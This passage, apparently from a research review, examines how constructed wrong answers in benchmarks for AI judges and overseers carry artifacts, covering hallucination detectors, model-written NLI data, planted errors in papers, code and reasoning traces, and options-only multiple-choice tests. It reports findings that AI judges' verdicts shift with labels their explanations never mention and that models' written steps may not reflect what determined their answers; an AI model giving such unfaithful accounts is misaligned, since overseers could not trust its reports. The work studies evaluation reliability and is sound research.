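Yes-or-no questions produced short responses with fewer errors, while other requests produced long responses with many errors, so part of the overall figure reflects the type of request. A long report also makes more claims, and a single false claim makes it wrong. An oversight experiment that mixes easy short questions with hard long ones would show a similar pattern even if constructing the wrong answers introduced no artifacts.

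### What a text-similarity score shows

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations comes from how researchers build benchmarks. They tested 22 detectors on 6 datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of those detectors on 2 of the datasets with 11 more models. Most of the detectors examine a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

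In four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the model processes ready-made answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated, meaning that a model answered normally and its answers were labeled afterwards. A detector that responds to artifacts of construction should do well on the first group and poorly on the second.

As a control, they used a score that needs no access to the model:

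score = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer))

The tfidf function turns a text into a list of weights, one for each word. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in that text and rare in the others. The cosine of the two lists is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. This score had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

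This method uses the reference answer, which a judge doesn't have, so it is not an answer-only baseline. A wrong answer can differ from the reference just because it is wrong. In one HaluEval example, the correct answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the wrong one is "U.S. Highway 70". A comparison with the reference reveals the difference, but nothing in "U.S. Highway 70" suggests an error. The formula also gives one number per pair of answers, so it is unclear how the correct answers get the scores that an AUROC requires. The 0.98 therefore doesn't show that a judge could spot HaluEval's wrong answers by their style.

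The contrast with freely generated answers is also less clear than a diagram in *PARALLAX* suggests. The diagram puts the AUROC of the similarity score at about 0.50 on datasets of such answers, but the results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench, higher than for TruthfulQA, and no value for RAGTruth.

A more relevant experiment tested DRIFT, a detector that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on how hidden states change between a model's layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the ready-made answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. This drop is consistent with DRIFT relying on artifacts, but natural errors may simply be harder to detect. The size of the drop is uncertain because other tables in the paper list AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.64 for DRIFT on the ready-made answers.

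Some detectors trained on labelled examples did not pick up the difference. SAPLMA, which examines the hidden states of a single layer, scored 0.54 on HaluEval and 0.91 on HaluBench. If HaluEval's wrong answers have a distinctive style, SAPLMA either did not detect it or could not use it.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the problem in HaluEval to prompts that contain both the correct and the wrong answer. Li and colleagues showed their judges one answer at a time, so this explanation doesn't apply to the benchmark as they used it.

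### When the same model writes both sides

One possible remedy is to have the model write the correct answers too, though the Story Cloze endings showed that this doesn't work reliably when people write both. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tried it with models in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that crowd workers had received for SNLI, and each model wrote a true, a neutral and a false sentence for about a third of the captions. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

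They then trained BERT classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on every test set, where guessing would score about 33%.

| Trained on sentences by | Tested on crowd workers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
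| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The labels were easier to predict from the models' sentences than from the crowd workers'. GPT-4's sentences were the easiest to classify, although its labels were the most accurate. In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. So checking that wrong answers really are wrong doesn't reveal artifacts.

A model can repeat a phrase much more often than crowd workers would. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in its false sentences, including one written for a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness. If a third of its roughly 134,000 training sentences are false, the phrase appears in more than one in five of the false ones. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Both phrases contradict many captions, as "sleeping" does in SNLI.

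The models also share some cues. A classifier trained on one model's sentences scored 68% to 81% on sentences from another model, but only 51% to 65% on sentences from the crowd workers. The classifier trained on the crowd workers' sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences and 72% on the workers' own. GPT-4 seems to have used some of the same shortcuts as the crowd workers, and more consistently.

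Part of this overlap may come from the shared prompt. Proebsting and Poliak found that many of the revealing words appear in the instructions given to all the models, such as "There" in GPT-4's true sentences and "Someone" in Llama's neutral ones. When experimenters use several generators to hide the habits of any one, the artifacts that the generators share will remain, especially if they all get the same instructions.

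The evidence on distractors for multiple-choice tests is less direct. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, estimated how common the subject of each option is in a large collection of text. They searched the collection for related passages using only the options, not the question, then counted how many passages were closest to each option. Among the options "Paris", "Tallinn" and "Antananarivo", for example, Paris would be the most common. Correct answers tended to be more common than distractors, and always choosing the most common option in Wikipedia scored up to 9.0% above random guessing.

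Distractors written by language models and by experts often showed similar patterns, so these patterns are not specific to models. As evidence that models resemble one another, Zotos and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that models from different families give very similar answers to open-ended questions. The models' distractors are therefore likely to be similar too, but the study didn't test distractors.

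### A token limit that looked like a weakness in the judge

In Ballı's study, a mistake in construction lowered a judge's score. The study compared how well three AI judges, DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM, recognise false answers in Turkish and English. The English answer pairs came from HaluEval. For the Turkish pairs, Ballı gave DeepSeek the first 80 words of Wikipedia articles and asked it for one answer faithful to the text and one wrong answer.

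GLM scored about 0.64 on 500 Turkish pairs, compared with 0.96 on the English ones. Three further checks seemed to confirm that GLM had a problem with these items:

- **Replication.** The first 50 pairs had given 0.54, and the gap remained in the larger sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.68.
- **A plausible cause.** GLM's developers had trained an earlier version mostly on Chinese and English text, which could explain poor Turkish.
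- **A controlled swap.** Gemini wrote a new set of Turkish pairs, while the judges and the task stayed the same. GLM scored 1.00 on Gemini's pairs and 0.61 on a set of 200 from DeepSeek.

After the swap, Ballı concluded that the low score came from an interaction between the model that wrote the answers and the model that judged them. Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's wrong answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about forty-five, but this seemed to fit that explanation, since a very short answer gives a judge with weak Turkish little information.

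Ballı then read about twenty of DeepSeek's raw items and found no complete wrong answer among them. Overall, 81.0% of the wrong answers were the start of a chatty opening such as "Of course", 12.2% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments.

The program had limited output to five tokens (words or pieces of words) for both judging and writing. That is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut off DeepSeek's answers almost immediately. Gemini wrote its answers through separate code without that limit, so the swap appeared to confirm the effect. Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told the writer to leave out chatty openings. The share of valid wrong answers rose from 0% to 98.8%, and GLM scored 1.00 on a sample of 80 pairs.

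The limit had removed the flaws that the judge was supposed to find, and checking cannot help when both answers are identical. Unlike an ordinary artifact, shortness alone did not reveal which answer was wrong, because the correct answers in these pairs were also only about two words long on average.

The size of the effect depends on the measure. Ballı describes the selection score as how often a judge makes the same choice when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2. GLM's score on a simpler measure, how often it chose the correct answer, rose from 0.845 to 0.99 after the correction.

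The same mistake distorted a second result. Ballı also measured whether judges prefer an answer with a bullet point in front of it to the same answer without one. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version in 43% of the Turkish pairs when the answer had one or two words, and in 81% when it had 16 or more. The preference had looked similar in Turkish and English only because the answers were very short in both sets.

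### Checking the items before scoring the judge

Ballı relates this failure to the test oracle problem in software engineering. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no oracle that is easy to apply. When a program makes a wrong answer by editing a correct one, a simple check is available because the two texts must differ in a known way.

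Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and had a program change the first number in 30 of them, deliberately leaving the other 20 unchanged. Comparing each result with its original identified all 30 changed sentences and all 20 unchanged ones.

This comparison only checks whether the text changed, so it would miss an edit that leaves the sentence true, or a stray number like the "4" in the braking example. But it would have flagged the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that repeated the correct answer, and a word count would have flagged most of the others. Ballı is right that no such check can tell whether a complete, fluent answer is wrong in the intended way.

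For model-generated answers, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each combination of model, language and prompt before computing any scores. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a reader must read 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are.

Reading would also expose a cue as common as GPT-4's mentions of swimming pools, which should appear about four times in 20 of its false sentences. Reading is much less likely to reveal that wrong answers are one or two words longer on average, because a reader would have to count the words and know which answers are wrong.

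## Artifacts left by editing a correct answer

An editor makes a wrong answer by changing as little of a correct one as possible. The result has nearly the same length, tone, layout and topic as the original, so it lacks most of the differences that give away wrong answers written from scratch.

The statements in an answer depend on one another, so changing one can make it conflict with others. A classifier that only counts words will usually miss this, because neither of two conflicting numbers is suspicious by itself. A judge who reads the whole answer may notice the conflict without knowing which number is right.

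### What an edit leaves behind

An edit can change the register, or level of formality, of the writing. If a person wrote a solution in sentences like "then you just divide by three" and a model inserted the line "it is important to note that the total requirement is consequently lower", the inserted line would stand out even to a reader who can't follow the calculation.

Other signs come from text that the editor left unchanged. The main result of a research paper may appear in the abstract, a table and the conclusion, so an editor who changes only the table makes it contradict the other two. In a program, the editor may change the code so that it reads a spreadsheet's header row, but leave in place a comment that the row is skipped.

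*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to avoid both comments that announce a bug and existing comments that the bug makes false. The researchers had two models add one bug each to programs from coding competitions. The prompt told the models to avoid comments and formatting changes, which should stop them from announcing their bugs but also gives them no reason to update existing comments. An automatic check confirmed that the programs still had valid syntax. Granger and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a plausible bug, and that naturally occurring faults would be more realistic.

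An edit can also leave one oddly specific sentence, because experimenters need the flaw to be definitely false and that is hard to achieve with a vague claim. For example, a summary of a novel might say that a woman grows up by the sea, quarrels with her brother and moves to the city, then add that she left home on 14 March. Someone who hasn't read the novel may suspect the date because nothing else in the summary is so precise. A person who misremembered the novel would be more likely to get a general point wrong, such as who started the quarrel.

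### One calculation, edited three ways

Consider another invented question. A 3-kilowatt heater warms 60 litres of water from 20 to 50 degrees Celsius. How long does this take if no heat escapes? The correct solution has five steps:

> 1. Sixty litres of water has a mass of 60 kilograms.
> 2. The temperature has to rise by 30 degrees.
> 3. Warming 1 kilogram of water by 1 degree takes 4.2 kilojoules.
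> 4. The water therefore needs 60 × 30 × 4.2 = 7,560 kilojoules.
> 5. The heater supplies 3 kilojoules per second, so it takes 2,520 seconds, or 42 minutes.

An editor changes the 4.2 in step 3 to 2.1, roughly the specific heat of ice. A student could make the same mistake by reading the wrong line of a reference table. The editor can stop there or carry the change into one or both of the later steps.

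| Version | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 60 × 30 × 4.2 = 7,560 | 2,520 seconds, or 42 minutes |
| Step 3 changed | 2.1 | 60 × 30 × 4.2 = 7,560 | 2,520 seconds, or 42 minutes |
| Steps 3 and 4 changed | 2.1 | 60 × 30 × 2.1 = 3,780 | 2,520 seconds, or 42 minutes |
| Steps 3, 4 and 5 changed | 2.1 | 60 × 30 × 2.1 = 3,780 | 1,260 seconds, or 21 minutes |

If the edit changes only step 3, a judge who knows no physics can see 2.1 in one line and 4.2 in the next. They can even guess which is wrong, because the multiplication in step 4 and the time in step 5 both agree with 4.2. Asking judges to name the faulty step therefore doesn't prevent them from using the mismatch. The final answer of 42 minutes is also still correct, so a judge who approves it is right about the conclusion and wrong about the reasoning, and the experimenter has to decide which of the two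 the label describes.

When steps 3 and 4 are both changed, the conflicting numbers are no longer next to each other. To find a problem, the judge has to divide 3,780 by 3 and notice that the result is 1,260, not 2,520. This takes some patience but no knowledge of physics. A judge who does it will probably report an error in step 5, while the experimenter's notes place the error in step 3.

With steps 3, 4 and 5 changed, every line follows from the one before. To find the error, the judge has to know the figure for water, look it up, or have enough experience with water heaters to recognize that 21 minutes is too short. Any of these would also help the judge find a real student's mistake.

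Even the last version could contain a leftover if the solution were longer. If it had opened with "It takes about 42 minutes" or included a chart of the temperature over time, the editor would have had to change those too.

### Is finding a contradiction real checking?

As with the stray "4" in the braking example, there is a good argument that spotting a contradiction is a legitimate way to catch a wrong answer. A contradiction is a real error, and people make such errors when they copy a number wrongly or revise one paragraph and forget another. Language models may also contradict themselves because, as research has found, the steps they write do not always reflect what determined their answer. A model could write 2.1 and still arrive at 42 minutes. An experimenter who dismissed every contradiction as an artifact would be discounting a useful skill.

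The counterargument is that someone who really believed the figure was 2.1 would have multiplied by 2.1. A judge who rejects the solution because of the mismatch has not shown that they could catch a student who used the wrong figure throughout. Conceptual errors that leave the final answer correct can also be rare, as they were in *EngTrace*.

Both arguments are sound, so it doesn't help to classify contradictions in general as flaws or artifacts. It is more useful to ask, for each check a judge might make, whether the same check would find errors of the same kind that nobody planted. The experimenter has to name both the check and the kind of error, since the answer can change with either.

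- **A wrong physical figure.** The judge compares the numbers in neighbouring steps. Someone who made this mistake honestly would normally use the wrong figure consistently, so the comparison would find nothing. Success on the edited version comes from the artifact.
- **A slip in arithmetic.** Suppose the editor leaves step 3 alone and writes in step 5 that 7,560 divided by 3 is 2,250. The judge repeats the division. People make such slips without any editor, and repeating the division finds them. This is real checking, although the error is just as artificial as the other one.
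- **A bug that contradicts a comment.** The judge compares the comment with the code. A programmer who knew what to do and typed it wrongly may leave a correct comment above faulty code, so the check works on real slips. A programmer who misunderstood the task would probably write a comment and code that agree with each other and are both wrong.

The second and third cases suggest describing the kind of error by its cause, such as a slip or a mistaken belief. If the kind is just "an error in a calculation", almost any check will pass the test, because some honest error would trigger it.

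Experimenters can estimate how much editing helps judges find an error by collecting naturally occurring wrong answers with the same kind of flaw and having judges apply the same check to these and to the edited answers. If comparing steps exposed 60% of the planted errors and 15% of the natural ones, the gap of 45 percentage points would be an estimate of what editing contributed. Natural examples of a particular flaw may be scarce, but researchers have them for some software bugs and can compare them with programs in which a tool has changed a single operator.

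### Errors planted across research papers

Long documents are the hardest to edit consistently, because authors repeat their main claims and later sections rely on earlier ones. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, attempted this on a large scale. Their benchmark consists of 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers, with some papers appearing in two versions. Each version has one planted error, and a model's task is to find the passage that contains it. Xi and colleagues built the benchmark as follows:

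1. They collected 623 papers accepted at a major 2025 conference, along with the source files from which the papers are typeset.
2. A model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5, read each paper and listed its main claims.
3. For each claim, the model planted one error that undermined it. The model could change several passages in different sections so that the paper stayed coherent.
4. New instances of the same model removed errors that were invalid or looked too easy. Another instance then searched each altered paper for the error, and the researchers discarded every error that it found.
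5. They turned the remaining files into PDFs and kept one altered version per paper from each model's set.

The instructions in the third step addressed most of the artifacts described above. They ruled out numerical typos and any sentence that directly contradicted its neighbour. They also required an error that the paper's authors might really have made, and a paper that would still seem coherent to a casual reader. The model had to copy the original passage exactly so that a program could find and replace it. If the copy was slightly off, the program replaced the closest match if it was more than 90% similar.

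The filters removed most of the errors, leaving 32% of Gemini's 4,025 and 5% of GPT 5's 9,154 at the PDF stage. Xi and colleagues looked at some of the discarded errors and found four main reasons for removal. One was a direct internal contradiction, so the models had produced contradictions despite the instructions.

Survival also depended on where the edit was made. Errors confined to the literature review were among the most likely to survive the filters, at 47% for Gemini and 16% for GPT 5. GPT 5's errors that spanned the introduction, methods and results survived only 3% of the time. One possible reason is that little else in a paper depends on its literature review, while an edit across three sections has more chances to contradict other parts of the paper. Xi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and errors in different sections may also differ in how subtle they are.

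Human annotators checked 118 planted errors, 59 from each model. They judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT 5's to be valid scientific errors and saw no surface inconsistencies. This suggests that the edited passages read naturally. But the annotators knew an editor had made the changes they were judging, so the check doesn't measure how often a reader could pick out the edited passage from the rest of the paper.

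Xi and colleagues then gave the PDFs to five models and asked each to list up to ten passages with serious errors, in order of importance. The table shows how often the planted error was in the first passage listed, the first three or the first ten.

| Model | First passage | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
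| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These models' low detection rates suggest that the edits left few glaring artifacts, but the rates are partly a result of the filtering, which had already discarded every error that the inserting model could find. The filtering removes both errors with obvious artifacts and errors that a model can find by understanding the paper. The remaining errors are hard to find, but that doesn't show that they are realistic.

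The scoring also depends only on which passages a model picks, not on its explanation. A model succeeds if one of those passages matches the altered text or another passage that the error makes false, so a model that picked a passage because it read oddly would get the same credit as one that understood the flaw.

One example shows the kind of inconsistency that can remain. The paper is about groups of reviewers who secretly agree to review one another's work. Conferences assign papers to reviewers using a score based on how closely the paper matches the reviewer's expertise (the similarity, from 0 to 1) and whether the reviewer has asked to review it (a bid). In the original, the score is half the similarity, and a bid doubles the score. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1 instead. At a similarity of 0.52, the average in one of the datasets, a bid raises the score from 0.26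 to 0.52 in the original but only to 0.36 in the altered version.

Bids now have much less influence, so colluding reviewers should find it harder to get the papers they want. But the altered paper still reports the original results, in which they obtained up to 30% of their target papers without being caught. Nothing near the formula contradicts it, and a reader without technical knowledge would have no reason to question it. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the error when it read the PDF. Grok 4 listed the formula as the sixth of its seven passages, which counted as a success.

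This is a mixed case by the criterion above. If the experiments had really used the weaker formula, they would have produced lower numbers and the paper would have been consistent. Checking whether the formula could have produced the reported results would then have revealed nothing. But the same check would catch researchers who ran one method and described another by accident, a mistake researchers do make. A judge's success on this item is therefore evidence that they can catch faulty descriptions of a method, but little evidence that they can recognise a badly chosen one.

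### How FindTheFlaws made its flawed solutions

*FindTheFlaws* combines five datasets, with flawed solutions made in several ways. Two of the datasets do not use editing. The medical answers are a model's own attempts at exam questions, so their errors occurred naturally. In a dataset covering law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, models had to argue for both answers to each two-option question, so half of their arguments defended a wrong answer. Nobody told the models which mistakes to make.

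The other three datasets contain planted errors:

- **Science and mathematics problems.** Recchia and colleagues divided expert-written solutions into numbered steps, one sentence to a step. GPT-4 then produced a corrupted version and reported which step it had changed and what wrong answer resulted. The researchers reviewed and revised these solutions, and kept 95 questions.
- **Graduate-level science questions.** When experts revised GPT-4's drafts, they aimed to fool a non-expert who could search the internet.
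- **Programming problems.** GPT-4 added a subtle bug to a correct program that a person had written. The researchers ran the problem's test cases and kept only the programs that failed, a check that *Tricky²* lacks.

The first two procedures encourage the model or expert to carry an error through. GPT-4 had to state the wrong answer that followed from its change, and the experts had to write solutions with a clear "first error" and a wrong final answer. The phrase "first error" suggests that later steps may be wrong because they build on an earlier one, as in the fully changed heater calculation. Even so, the final answer happened to be correct in four of the 95 corrupted solutions, despite serious mistakes in the calculation.

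The set of graduate-level questions may have another artifact, because experts revised far more of the flawed solutions than the correct ones. GPT-4 also drafted the correct solutions, by rearranging the question writers' explanations into steps, and experts reviewed them. The experts revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 correct solutions (24%) and modified 165 of the 198 flawed ones (83%). If expert revision leaves traces, such as a less formal tone, shorter sentences or a different way of writing formulas, those traces will be much more common in the flawed solutions.

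The programming set has a similar imbalance. People wrote all of its correct programs, while its wrong ones are human programs that GPT-4 edited to add a bug. If GPT-4 also tidied the spacing or renamed a variable, those changes would predict the label. Recchia and colleagues then selected programs whose bugs GPT-4 had failed to detect. Like the search step in *FLAWS*, this removes whatever GPT-4 could notice, but a person or a newer model may notice other things.

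The collection does offer some protection against judges who succeed for the wrong reason. In their tests of AI models, Recchia and colleagues scored whether the model called a solution flawed separately from whether it identified the error that the experts had recorded. For the two sets of stepwise solutions, the model had to find the first error. A model that rejected a solution because of its style would fail this second test. The test offers less protection when an edit breaks a solution's consistency, because the step that disagrees with all the others is often the one that the editor changed, as in the heater example.

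### Single errors in reasoning traces

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used edited reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer, to test which format best helps people spot mistakes. GPT-5 worked through arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller questions. The researchers kept the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six.

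They planted errors in the traces for nine of these problems, producing 42 edited traces, and confirmed by hand that each contained exactly one intended error. The error was either an incorrect calculation or an incorrect premise, meaning a fact or assumption that contradicts the problem or an earlier step.

Fifty participants then reviewed a mixture of edited and correct traces. Adding up the results for the six formats gives the following totals:

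| What participants did | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an edited trace as possibly wrong | 163 of 173 | 94% |
| Flagged a correct trace as possibly wrong | 32 of 227 | 14% |
| Chose the edited step, when they picked a step in an edited trace | 109 of 153 | 71% |
| Named the right type of error, when they had chosen the edited step | 43 of 109 | 39% |

Participants were much better at sensing that something was wrong than at explaining it. This would happen if they reacted to a mismatch without working out its cause, but also if the errors were easy to see and the categories hard to tell apart, since a wrong number can look like a bad calculation or a false assumption. The share who chose the edited step ranged from 52% to 96% across formats, with only 21 to 41 responses per format.

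Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with planted errors and some without. Participants could therefore notice, without checking any step, when a trace had a different number from the others, however good the editing was.

Whether the participants' success would carry over to real errors also depends on the type of premise error. Models do misread questions, and a judge can catch a misreading by rereading the question, whether or not the error was planted. Success at catching a premise that contradicts an earlier step is less certain to carry over, because that depends on how often GPT-5 contradicts itself in unedited work. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that people's success at checking may depend on the type and location of the planted error. The 113 problems they set aside may contain some of the evidence needed to test whether success carries over to real errors,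 because GPT-5 answered each of them incorrectly in at least one format.

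## Whether judges act on the artifacts

A classifier's success on an answer-only baseline shows only that the answers contain a detectable cue. A judge may not notice the cue, or may notice it and still rely on the evidence.

Researchers can look for signs that a judge is using an artifact by hiding the evidence from the judge, changing only the artifact, or reading the judge's stated reasons.

### What each test can show

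When a judge sees the answers without the question or passage, a score near chance means it can get little from the answers alone. A high score means it can get something from them, but it may behave differently once it has the evidence.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore context. They took items that a classifier had labelled correctly from part of the input, and edited the rest so that the correct label changed. Suppose the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping" and the premise changes from "A man is riding a bicycle" to "A man is snoring in bed". The hypothesis now follows from the premise instead of contradicting it, but a model that relied on the word "sleeping" would still answer "contradiction". They found that models trained on datasets with many artifacts could still use the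 context to override them.

Changing only the cue gives more direct evidence. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) calls a judge cue-invariant if neither its verdict nor its explanation changes when researchers alter a cue and keep the judged texts the same. Changing the cue alone is easy when it is a label attached to an answer. Length and phrasing are part of the answer, so researchers have to change the text without changing the flaw. A longer answer may also make the flaw harder to find.

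Reading the judge's stated reasons is easy but less reliable, since judges can leave out a cue that influenced them or mention one that made no difference.

### Reasoning models that see only the options

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models multiple-choice items with and without the question. They used 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects). The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and the prompt told them to use any strategy necessary.

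The table gives the accuracy of six of the models when they saw only the options. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 54% | 47% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 52% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46% | 53% | 43% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45% | 48% | 42% | 44% |
| Command R | 45% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
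| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43% | 44% | 40% | 39% |

GPT-5, which is not in the table, reached 55.7% on ARC. All 12 models also did well above chance on Super GPQA. When the models did not have the question, reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when they did. When GPT-5 Mini reasoned longer, its accuracy without the question rose only slightly.

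On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question than without it, so the options alone can't explain their normal scores. But on Super GPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered directly, though the gap was wider when they used reasoning.

To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces for ARC items, from three models that had done well without the question. The traces contained five strategies:

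- **Recalling a fact.** A model picked an option because it was true in general, such as a statement about needing energy to survive.
- **Eliminating false options.** A model rejected a food chain because rabbits don't eat mice.
- **Finding a pattern.** A model noticed that three of the options were non-renewable resources.
- **Inferring the question.** A model worked out what the question probably was and answered it.
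- **Using a surface cue.** A model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

Balepur and colleagues regard only the last as a shallow shortcut, because the others use knowledge or reasoning the test is supposed to measure. Inferring the question worked well. When a model chose the right option, the question it had guessed matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong option. The models may have remembered some of the questions from training, although none of the guesses matched a question word for word.

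Some of these strategies still depend on how the test writer assembled the options. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model inferred that the question was about renewable resources and chose trees. This worked because the distractors shared a property that the correct answer lacked. A judge who has to accept or reject a single free-form answer wouldn't have other options to compare it with.

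Surface cues did not explain the models' success. On ARC, a model's odds of choosing correctly were about half as high when it used a surface cue in its trace. On MMLU, no strategy reliably predicted success or failure.

Balepur and colleagues got clearer evidence that a model had used a cue by changing the options in one item. The question asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model switched to the glass bottle. They can therefore tell which feature decided the answer, though only for this item.

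They also checked whether the models honestly reported such changes in their traces. They altered 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct option or replacing an option with "banana", and the three models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. But these changes are conspicuous, and models that aren't shown the question have little else to discuss. They might not mention a subtler difference, such as one option being two words longer than the others.

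When the same three models were shown the question, they still sometimes mentioned surface cues in their traces, but usually after solving the problem. In a question about a turtle, for example, one model remarked that some of the speeds were implausibly fast. A judge that mentions a cue in its trace therefore may not have needed it.

### Labels that change verdicts without appearing in the reasons

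Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, studied the opposite failure, in which a cue affects the verdict but the judge doesn't mention it. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 200 pairs and briefly explain why. Half the pairs were answers to everyday questions from the ELI5 dataset, and half were short stories from LitBench.

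The researchers attached a one-sentence claim about origin or age to each text, such as that a human expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950. They then swapped the two labels and asked the judge to choose again. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the ELI5 pairs when that answer was labeled "new" and the other "old", and in 42 after the swap. The difference of 30 percentage points is the verdict shift. The table gives this shift for every comparison, in percentage points toward the label named first.

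| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert or unknown source | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human or unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With 100 pairs, the smallest shifts are three or four verdicts, which minor changes in wording might also produce. But all 17 shifts go in the expected direction. More verdicts changed than the figures show, because changes toward a label cancel out changes away from it.

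The judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned a label. The cue acknowledgment rate, which Marioriyad and colleagues define as the share of explanations that mention the cue, was therefore zero in every condition. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better, which invites comments about the text. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which uses the same two measures, judges are expected to acknowledge cues only when they are relevant. The zero rate matters only because the verdicts shifted, since judges that ignored the labels would have had nothing to acknowledge.

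The labels were not artifacts. The researchers added them to existing texts and swapped them, so they didn't predict which text was better. A judge might also have good reason to trust an expert's explanation, but little reason to prefer a story because it is new. The experiment still shows that an experimenter can't rule out that a cue influenced the judge just because the judge's reasons never mention it.

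### Padding the wrong answer

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tests a cue that does occur in constructed wrong answers. Each of its 2,092 pairs contains a correct answer and one in which GPT-4o planted an error. Seven models had to pick the better answer. The researchers then made two altered versions of every pair. In one, GPT-4o rewrote the answers in a more formal and authoritative tone, keeping the length within 20% of the original. In the other, it roughly doubled the length of only the flawed answer and preserved the error.

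| Judge | Verdicts that changed after polishing | Verdicts that changed after padding | Correct on both the plain and the padded pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.4% | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 34.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 33.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 15.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 12.9% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 12.2% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 92.9% |

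Polishing had little effect, perhaps because it changed both answers and so gave judges no reason to prefer one for its tone. Padding lengthened only the flawed answer and affected some judges much more than polishing did.

The study doesn't give separate accuracies for the padded pairs, but its other figures put bounds on them. When the correct answer came first, only 245 of the 2,092 plain pairs misled any of the seven judges, so each judge got at least 88.3% right. GPT-4o-mini was right on both the plain and padded versions of 51.0% of the pairs. If the padded pairs also had the correct answer first, at least 37.3% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and at most 4.1% went from wrong to right. Padding therefore lowered its accuracy by at least 33 percentage points. The same calculation gives a loss of at least 19 points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama.

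Judges might have lost accuracy because they prefer longer answers, or because a planted error is harder to find in a longer text. The prompt also asked which answer was more "accurate, complete, and reliable", and a padded answer can look more complete. Padding the correct answer by the same amount would help separate these explanations. If judges then recovered most of their accuracy, the difference in length would be responsible for most of the loss.

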